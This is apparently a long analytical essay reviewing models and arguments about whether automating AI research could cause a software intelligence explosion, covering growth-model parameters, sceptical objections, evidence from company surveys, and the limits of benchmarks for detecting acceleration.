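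Later work concentrated on software, where a feedback loop could run fastest. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how quickly past research effort had improved AI algorithms and concluded that a loop of AI improving AI software could overcome diminishing returns. They also considered whether the loop would be slowed by the months it takes to train a new system from scratch and by the expensive experiments often needed to test new algorithms. They argued that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so both could get shorter as the loop went on.

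In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate the size of the effect. Their scenario begins when a company fully automates AI research, which they define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI copies that think 30 times as fast. They assume that the company's computing power stays fixed from then on and that people never slow progress, for example by pausing to check that a new system is safe. Under these assumptions, the outcome depends mainly on three quantities.

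One is the initial jump in speed. The company has 900 times as much research labour, but progress speeds up by much less because the copies duplicate one another's work and have to share the same chips for experiments. Five AI researchers asked for a direct estimate thought overall AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. Software accounts for about half of recent progress, so that average corresponds to software improving about 10 times as fast. A simple economic formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements.

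Another is r. Their estimate starts from Epoch AI's data on image recognition and reaches its final value through five adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training stage count too | 4 |
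| Computing power for experiments has stopped growing | 3 |
| There are no new, larger scales of hardware at which to find easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The last quantity is how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling, which they put at 6 to 16 factors of ten. They guess that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take between a hundred and a million times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Human learning also leaves room for improvement, since even an expert in machine learning spends only a few hours a day learning anything relevant to the job. They say this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. In the model, r falls steadily as the software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling.

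Davidson and Houlden then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. They found about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress. Three years is roughly the time between the releases of GPT-2 in 2019 and ChatGPT. They give about a 40% chance of three years of progress within four months. They don't expect thirty years of progress in one year without a major change in how AI works.

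The authors acknowledge that these probabilities are less solid than they look. The r of 1.2 is only just above 1, and one more adjustment that lowered it by a fifth would turn acceleration into deceleration. They allow for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and about 58% of that range lies above 1. Their claim that progress will probably (about 60%) keep speeding up after the initial jump therefore restates the range they chose, and the simulation adds nothing to it.

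The forecast of three years of AI progress in one year depends less on r than the forecast of ten does. If software progress became 8 times as fast and stayed at that speed, a year would bring eight years of software progress, which Davidson and Houlden count as four years of AI progress overall. In their median case, r drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings available before the ceiling. The milder forecast therefore depends mostly on the initial jump, while ten years in one usually requires r to stay high for a long time. Someone who doubts that the loop can run away still has reason to take the milder forecast seriously, unless they also doubt the initial jump.

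### How well can researchers replace chips?

The initial jump and r both depend on how much extra researchers can achieve without extra chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that a given percentage increase in labour always has the same percentage effect on research effort, however scarce computing power becomes. With their median values, quadrupling the amount of labour at the same quality doubles research effort, before any allowance for duplication. In their model, this stays true even after labour has grown a millionfold.

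Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace this assumption with a number to be estimated, the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, for instance by choosing their experiments better, and an explosion requires only that λ be greater than β. If it is below 1, the available chips limit total research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research goes on. In that case human researchers alone could have set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

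Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If researchers need raw computing power, the estimate is 2.58, well within the range that allows an explosion. If they need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current models, it is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points. They also had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio taken from a report about OpenAI in 2024. The data therefore don't show which estimate a forecaster should use, although the choice could determine whether the model predicts an explosion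 at all.

### Feedback through chips, money and rival companies

In reality the supply of chips would not stay fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several areas of research at once. Progress in one can raise productivity in the others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

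Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this model, show how to add up the loops. In the explosive example above, the existing software contributes 1 − β = 0.5 and the AI researchers contribute λ = 0.6, so the total, p, is 1.1. When β was 0.7, the total was only 0.9 and growth slowed down. But if better AI also led to better chips, and this loop contributed another 0.2, the total would be back at 1.1. A software loop too weak to cause an explosion by itself could therefore still contribute to one. They tentatively estimate that the real total is still too low for an explosion, but rising.

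Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% of the work automated in other sectors, growth reached infinity within six years. This result has no probability attached, and it depends on the demanding condition that AI does all software research. They report that bottlenecks don't change the conclusion if task automation advances fast enough. A reader who expects a few tasks to remain unautomated for a decade has little reason to accept the six-year figure.

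Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the loop more like an epidemic. An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other, and Burtsev asks whether each gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next generation of systems. His reproduction number is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Unlike the standard equation, his model includes a delay between finding an improvement and having a new system that can use it. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and the delay is six months, extra research effort can speed up progress, but the effect of a small gain can't double faster than about once every ten months unless developers shorten the delay.

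The same model suggests that forecasters could go wrong by studying one company at a time. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, so neither could sustain an acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers or staff who change jobs, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1, which is enough to sustain one. Burtsev uses his numerical scenarios to show how such a system behaves and attaches no dates or probabilities to them.

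### Coding and research taste

Most of these models treat research labour as a single quantity, but writing code for an experiment takes different abilities from deciding which experiment to run. AI might master coding years earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore models them separately. In this model, AI first automates coding, then *research taste*, the judgement to pick promising experiments and learn the most from them. In the final stage, AI with superhuman taste improves its successors until they reach superintelligence.

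Separating coding from taste matters for predicting the speed of takeoff. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines the two in one quantity, and says that it can therefore predict when automation will arrive but not how fast progress will be afterwards. If superhuman taste made AI research many times more efficient, the takeoff could be faster than the simpler model implies.

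The AI Futures forecasters get their probabilities by running the model with many different settings. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its builders, there is a 38% chance of an explosion driven by taste alone, in which each improvement in judgement speeds up the next enough that every round takes less time than the last. Many runs without such an explosion still reach superintelligence quickly. The median run takes five years to go from fully automated coding to superintelligence. This interval depends heavily on how much an AI's taste improves each time the effective computing power used to train it doubles, which is hard to measure because taste itself is.

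Lifland's own median for the same interval is two years, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's is a year and a half. Both are among the people who know the model best, and both expect a takeoff less than half as long as its central estimate, based on their own judgement of considerations outside the model.

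## The view that no explosion will happen

Many AI researchers and philosophers expect AI to keep improving without an explosion. If they are right, prediction is much easier, because each year's systems will be somewhat better than the last year's. Forecasters can extrapolate over short periods and correct their errors as they go, without having to guess what a superhuman mind would do.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend a view of this kind. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so they don't deny that AI could change a great deal, but they reject a fast takeoff. They therefore look only one stage ahead, and expect to see what follows more clearly once it is closer. Someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers.

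Even gradual progress wouldn't make everything predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that the harm from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had expected soon had not happened. Gradual progress helps mainly by giving people time to notice and respond to what they failed to predict.

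### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers set out what the sceptics have to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
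2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The conclusion could therefore be true without an intelligence explosion in GovAI's sense, which requires years of progress to happen in months.

Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to be able to produce it much faster. Engineers might also copy the workings of a brain. Premise 2 depends on whether the method that produces AI can be improved. Parents already create human-level intelligence, but they can't improve the process to produce geniuses. Programmers, however, can nearly always improve programs and learning algorithms.

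Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the systems are more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer. If each gain is instead half the one before, progress levels off at about 21% above the starting point. Chalmers thought the proportionality thesis was the most promising place to attack his argument, and when he replied to 26 commentaries on the paper two years later, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on it.

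Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow. Chalmers answers that the argument requires only an ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, and another ability that people care about and that rises along with it, such as scientific reasoning. But the second ability might not rise with the first. Cunningham and colleagues allow for AI that gets much better at the narrow tasks of AI research but not at most of the work the economy needs.

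Chalmers also adds the condition "absent defeaters" to every step. A *defeater* is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy or money, a ban, or a lack of desire to continue. He thought lack of motivation and deliberate prevention were the most likely. But when he asked staff and cadets at the West Point military academy whether the US government would try to prevent AI+, they agreed that it wouldn't, because a foreign power might then get there first. Someone who expects governments to prevent AI+ is making a political forecast and may agree with Chalmers about the technology.

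### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed attack on the thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. He thinks this claim is initially so improbable that it needs very strong evidence.

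One of his examples is a 1960 population model that fitted the data of its day but implied an infinite population by 2026. The world now has a little over eight billion people. Fast growth in the past is therefore poor evidence that growth will stay fast over many more orders of magnitude.

Chalmers's evidence for proportionality was that a small advantage in ability over an average person allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

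Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides his key evidence, drawn from a range of industries, products and firms. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and finds that the number has risen substantially while productivity has fallen sharply. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

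Thorstad uses this against a model in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. Bostrom based the model on the assumption that computing had improved at the rate of Moore's Law with roughly constant effort. If the effort rose 18-fold, each improvement was getting harder, and the history Bostrom appealed to is evidence against his model.

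This doesn't make an explosion impossible. Between 1971 and 2014, chips went through about 21 doublings at the Moore's Law rate, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That is about five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, which the growth models would express as an r of about 5. An explosion needs only an r above 1, so ideas can get much harder to find without stopping a feedback loop. Chips are a generous example, though, because using each discovery requires building new factories. Davidson and Houlden's figure for AI software was only 1.2.

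The finding also depends on measuring progress in percentages. That is the right measure for an intelligence explosion, because the models concern whether each doubling takes less time than the one before. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that benchmark. Absolute gains, by contrast, have grown. By Thorstad's figures, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so the first doubling added 3,500 transistors and the latest added about 57 billion.

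Thorstad's next objection is that one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation can be sped up without limit but the remaining tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. Hardware also has physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. Growth will certainly end somewhere because of these limits, but they don't show that it will end near the human level. Chalmers finds it unlikely that evolution happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence.

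Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But the measure for chess and Go was the Elo rating, which is logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Chalmers had noticed the general problem. If his own argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Thorstad can fairly answer that anyone who predicts a thousandfold increase in intelligence should specify the scale. Computing hardware has improved about 33 million times in fifty years, and few people would say that computers have become 33 million times as intelligent.

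### The record so far

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, relies less on theory than on what AI has failed to do. Writing at the end of November 2025, he says that no system had shown sustained self-improvement without human direction in the sixty years since Good's paper, and that people had devised every major architectural advance since 2023.

His claim about sustained self-improvement still seems true in late 2026, since nobody has publicly shown an AI system that improves itself generation after generation without people. His broader claim that progress depends entirely on human-controlled resources looks much weaker now, because METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI. Ord mentions that even in 2022, AI designed a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, which is what neural networks spend most of their time doing. That is useful for AI research,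 though it isn't a new architecture.

El Louadi also argues that progress shows no sign of accelerating. But he calculated his line for "observed" progress from the growth in computing power and a known scaling law (a formula that relates computing power to a model's error). Such a line couldn't show an acceleration caused by better algorithms.

His evidence for diminishing returns has a similar fault. He compares rising research spending with the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. That gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but a model that scores 90% can gain at most 10 more points, however fast it is improving in other ways.

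Sixty years without an explosion is also weaker evidence than it seems, because AI did almost none of the research for most of that time. It doesn't rule out a later explosion, especially if the feedback is getting stronger, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate.

El Louadi is most confident about alignment, where he says measured rates of catastrophic failure fell by orders of magnitude year after year. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that more capable models can still bring alignment problems that the standard techniques haven't fixed, though it doesn't directly contradict his claim, since no catastrophe occurred.

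### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would hold even if progress in the laboratory were quite fast. They separate the *invention* of a method from *innovation*, which turns it into useful products, and from *diffusion*, in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the example of programming. Large language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. Early users then make simple apps for themselves, and much later whole ways of working may adapt.

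Each stage has its own speed limits. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* restates the argument that companies need time to develop products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly complain that speculative writers assume advanced AI will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

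Slow adoption is a good reason to expect the economy to change more slowly than AI does. It is a much weaker reason to expect AI research to stay slow, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training finishes. The company doesn't first have to sell the model to hospitals or get regulators to approve it for driving lorries. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside an AI company while most offices still used older software.

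AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that AI diffuses slowly and that there are speed limits on its progress. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes it a normal technology.

Even if AI were adopted slowly, society wouldn't adapt to it automatically. According to the Knight Institute piece, policymakers have to invest heavily in resilience, meaning defences spread throughout society, or they may later be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

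### Would a tenfold speed-up be enough?

Thorstad says that using AI researchers wouldn't stop ideas from getting harder to find, because the difficulty comes from the problems and not from the researchers. That is true, but a much larger number of researchers can keep up the pace of discovery, at least for a while. The jump GovAI describes, from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions, is about a thousandfold.

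If the productivity of AI research falls as it did for Moore's Law, the new labour could sustain progress at ten times the ordinary rate for just under seven years. Working that fast would use up a factor of 10 of the new labour, leaving a factor of 100 to make up for falling productivity as ideas get harder to find. At the Moore's Law rate, productivity takes about 68 years of ordinary progress to fall a hundredfold, and the enlarged workforce would make that progress in a tenth of the time.

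This calculation is generous because it assumes that a thousand times as many researchers do a thousand times as much useful work. Davidson and Houlden expected 900 times as much labour to make software progress only about 8 times as fast, even at the start. But the calculation also keeps the workforce fixed after the initial jump, although more efficient software would allow it to grow. Ord notes that Jones, whose growth equation the modellers adapted, likewise explained the steady growth of technology by arguing that ideas got harder to find but new technology allowed the population to grow, which supplied more people to look for them.

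An intelligence explosion in GovAI's sense does not require growth towards infinity. Thorstad's own example of a bottleneck still allows a process to become ten times as fast, which would qualify even if progress later slowed and never came near the godlike machines he thinks so improbable. His arguments against those machines are strong, but a speedup of that size remains quite possible.

Such a burst would also give people much less time to adapt than gradual progress would. Ord warns that if each new model is a much larger step than the last, society loses the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does now, then in the two years it might take to pass a law, AI would make as much progress as it would in twenty years at the current pace.

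## Whether measurements can show an explosion coming

Modellers and doubters agree that ideas get harder to find and that AI could greatly increase the number of researchers looking for them. They disagree about which effect would be stronger. Measurements might need to be very precise to settle this, because a very small difference can change the answer in the growth model.

In that model, λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the table, only β varies. λ is 0.6, the constant k is 1 per year, and software efficiency starts at 1.

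| β | Efficiency after 2 years | Efficiency after 5 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.3 | 1,024 | after 10 years |
| 0.58 | 7.7 | 194 | after 50 years |
| 0.62 | 7.1 | 117 | never |

The last two values of β differ by only 7%, and after two years the efficiencies they give differ by about 8%. Nobody can measure software progress that precisely, so someone who watched for two years could hardly tell whether efficiency would become infinite in year 50 or never. The choice of β matters less for planning the next five years, because the software becomes more than a hundred times as efficient in all three cases.

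### Faster than exponential, but finite

The standard model also assumes that every improvement helps with research immediately. In practice, somebody has to build, train and test the improved system first. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the *generation time*, and he shows that whether growth can become infinite depends on it.

A quantity A that grows at a rate of A² per year goes from 1 to infinity in one year if improvements take effect continuously. If they take effect only once a year, each year adds A² to A, which goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after five years. This is faster than any exponential, but A is finite in every year. A also stays finite under any other growth equation if each round of improvement has a minimum length, because only finitely many rounds fit into a given period and each one adds a finite amount.

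Growth can become infinite at a finite date, which Ord calls *singular* growth, only if the rounds get shorter fast enough. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, about 12,000 rounds fit into ten years. Because that number is finite, A can't become infinite in that time, however much each round adds. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and A becomes infinite even if each round adds only 1.

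Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can keep falling towards zero. An AI can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but improving the main training stage takes months, and replacing the technique that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades. Quick redesigns improve only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out if the rest stays the same. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI was shortening generation times, continue at a much faster exponential rate once they could get no shorter, and level off later. The limit on generation times makes infinite growth less likely, but an explosion in GovAI's sense doesn't require infinite growth.

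### What a short record leaves open

Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, capability would still be finite at every date. In the standard model, however, growth rates that rise like this always make capability infinite by some date.

In Ord's general argument, one calculates the date when capability would become infinite by adding up the time that each small gain takes, from today's level all the way up. Measurements cover only the lowest part of that range. Two processes could match in everything observed so far, and then one could go to infinity while the other slowed down. So measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth unless one assumes a form for the equation. The modellers assume one, usually a power of A, so an estimate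 of r can be used to predict growth only if that form continues to hold.

All extrapolations have this problem, but engineers still use them. Ord accepts that a measured return above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and a return below 1 is some evidence against it. He would also want to know whether the return is rising or falling and how far the generation time could drop. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their current generation times.

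In practice, the loop may also start to amplify itself before anybody can see the change. Suppose that the reproduction number in Burtsev's epidemic-like model is 1.05, just above the threshold of 1, that improvements take six months to produce better systems, and that research gets harder fast enough to halve its productivity every year. The effect of a small extra gain would then take about 27 years to double. With a reproduction number of 1.5, it would take about three years. A loop that had only just begun to amplify itself would therefore look much like one that was about to die out.

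Fast progress can also be mistaken for self-amplification. A company that buys three times as many chips may progress much faster without any self-amplification. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of it. He would instead estimate, over several development cycles, how much each gain in AI ability adds to later research and how quickly the research gets harder. Existing benchmarks measure parts of this, but not how much a more capable model speeds up work on its successor.

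### A rough estimate

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop from the data available in September 2026. They asked whether it was strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. One point is a small step, such as the gain from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8.

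Their reasoning goes round the loop once:

1. A new model scores one point higher than the last, and using it raises research effort by some percentage. Take 15%.
2. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that 15% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient.
3. Among past models, 1% more computing power in training went with about 0.065 more points on the index. They assume that a 1% gain in the efficiency of algorithms does as much.
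4. A 15% gain in efficiency is therefore worth about one point, so the original point has produced another one.

The gains grow from one round to the next if each point adds more than 15% to research effort, and shrink if it adds less.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies then didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15% per point, the engineers would have reported a ninefold gain, so the loop seems too weak for self-sustaining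 acceleration.

### How much does the estimate depend on its inputs?

The fourfold gain is the engineers' impression, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also concerns the tasks people do, which are only part of research. And it doesn't quite match the index, because Anthropic reported it with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only 4% per point.

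These problems suggest that 9% is too high as an average, but an average can also hide a recent increase. If engineers became only 20% more productive over the first 8 points, their productivity would have to grow by a factor of 3.3 over the other 8 to reach a total factor of 4. That is 16% per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

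The threshold is no more certain than the estimate, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published figures for that vary widely. The tripling comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers the main training stage. Other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. The next table shows the results of their calculation with each figure, with everything else unchanged.

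| Yearly gain in the efficiency of algorithms | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models, main training stage) | 42% |
| 2.5 times (largest models, main training stage) | 18% |
| 3 times (the figure they used) | 15% |
| 3.5 times (whole process) | 13% |
| 10 times (whole process) | 7% |

With the highest figure, the threshold falls below 9%, and the same survey answer would mean that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. Using that figure with the other inputs isn't quite consistent, because they come from different kinds of data. Still, the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on which published estimate one chooses.

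The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That could be a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and there is almost no public data on what the companies spend on running these agents. If the share is now large, total research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year. Unless algorithms have been improving correspondingly faster, the return to that effort is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the threshold is higher. But the hundredfold increase suggests that OpenAI finds AI much more useful for research than it did six months earlier.

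Direct evidence on what AI can contribute is mixed. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models released in 2025. METR, on the other hand, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT, and found that they made some improvements cheaply but roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell off much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is better evidence that returns can run out than of exactly where they do.

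### Do better algorithms need more chips?

A software-only explosion would require algorithms to keep improving while the number of chips stayed roughly the same. In the past, algorithms improved while the computing budgets of leading models grew about fourfold every year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out how much of that progress depended on the growth in computing.

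Algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main improvements of the period. Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient, and together they made it less than ten times as efficient. The team then surveyed other research for improvements they hadn't tested and found less than another factor of ten. The combined gain at small scales was therefore less than a hundredfold, which leaves most of the estimated gain unexplained.

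The missing part seems to come from improvements that help more as models get bigger. The most important is the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which all leading language models now use. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a difference of about 77 times. The transformer and a better rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains (on a logarithmic scale) that the team could reconstruct.

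On this account, much of the progress credited to a steady stream of new ideas came from a few ideas that produced larger gains as computers grew. An automated research company with a fixed stock of chips would not get that benefit. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate of r to allow for this, but given the experiments, they may not have lowered it enough.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the tripling, instead suggested from a statistical fit to historical models that improvements of this kind had been negligible. The experiments are more convincing on this point because they changed one thing at a time, whereas in the historical data better algorithms and bigger budgets usually arrived together. But the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and leading models are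 thousands of times larger. The figures for real budgets are therefore extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large scales, but give a reason this might change. Companies whose budgets grew every year had little incentive to look for algorithms that make the best use of a small one. If chips became scarce, or someone told an AI to improve itself on fixed hardware, research might turn to such algorithms. Nobody knows how much progress it would make, and we can't tell from a record of years when budgets were growing.

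Computing also limits research because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips contradict each other because one counts the computing that companies bought and the other counts experiments near the size of the largest models. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, so chips and people look like substitutes in the first estimate. In the second, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages because the largest models grew, but the companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

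Both estimates also assume that research always took a third as much computing as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of R&D computing going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio were constant, because every data point would shift by the same amount. But if the true ratio changed as the companies grew, both results could be wrong, and the result for large experiments could be badly wrong.

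An experiment inside a company would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, though that would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled. Managers might guess badly, but they at least know whether a shortage of researchers or of computing power is holding their teams back.

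### Measures that run out

AI capability is hard to measure, even without trying to work out what caused it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmarks are a poor guide to how far AI research has been automated. Most benchmarks test software engineering and leave out the choice of research ideas. Some of their problems may have appeared in the models' training data. Models also soon score so well that the benchmarks can't measure further improvement.

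METR designed its *time horizon* measure to avoid a fixed maximum score. METR times skilled people on a range of computer tasks and finds the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. It also reports a stricter version that requires 80% success. Chan and colleagues reported in March 2026 that, by the stricter standard, the best model could handle tasks that take expert coders an hour and ten minutes. But METR's longest tasks take people about 16 hours, and METR says the current set can't measure horizons beyond that. In May 2026 it could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The measure has therefore stopped working when people most want to know whether progress is speeding up.

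Longer tasks would fix that, but Ord has a more basic objection. If a machine goes from one mistake every hundred hours to one every thousand, and then to none, the average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but the machine has only gone from very reliable to perfectly reliable at the same job. Similarly, an AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kind of tasks METR tests, but it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality, and another system might be far better at harder problems.

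The same could happen with measures of efficiency because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the feedback loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms. AI might improve much faster at tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as speeding up code, than at messier work. A chart of algorithmic efficiency would then show an explosion that most people hardly noticed. The gains could spread later, for example if such a system found a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples.

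Whether progress seems to be accelerating can also depend on the choice of scale, as with chess ratings. The choice matters a lot for the kind of growth that anyone watching the charts is likely to see, though Ord shows that it doesn't matter for singular growth, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity on the same date.

### What the companies report

Since tests of the models have these limits, Chan and colleagues recommend watching the companies as well. They propose 14 measures, including the number of researchers, how those researchers spend their time, the share of R&D money spent on computing, and a list of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. If a company were replacing researchers with AI, the computing share would probably grow. But it would also grow if chips became more expensive, so they advise reading the measures together. The 14 measures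 don't include generation time, which matters most in Ord's analysis.

Anthropic has published several figures of this kind, and those that measure progress more directly are smaller. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported that each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not believe AI had even doubled the speed of its research.

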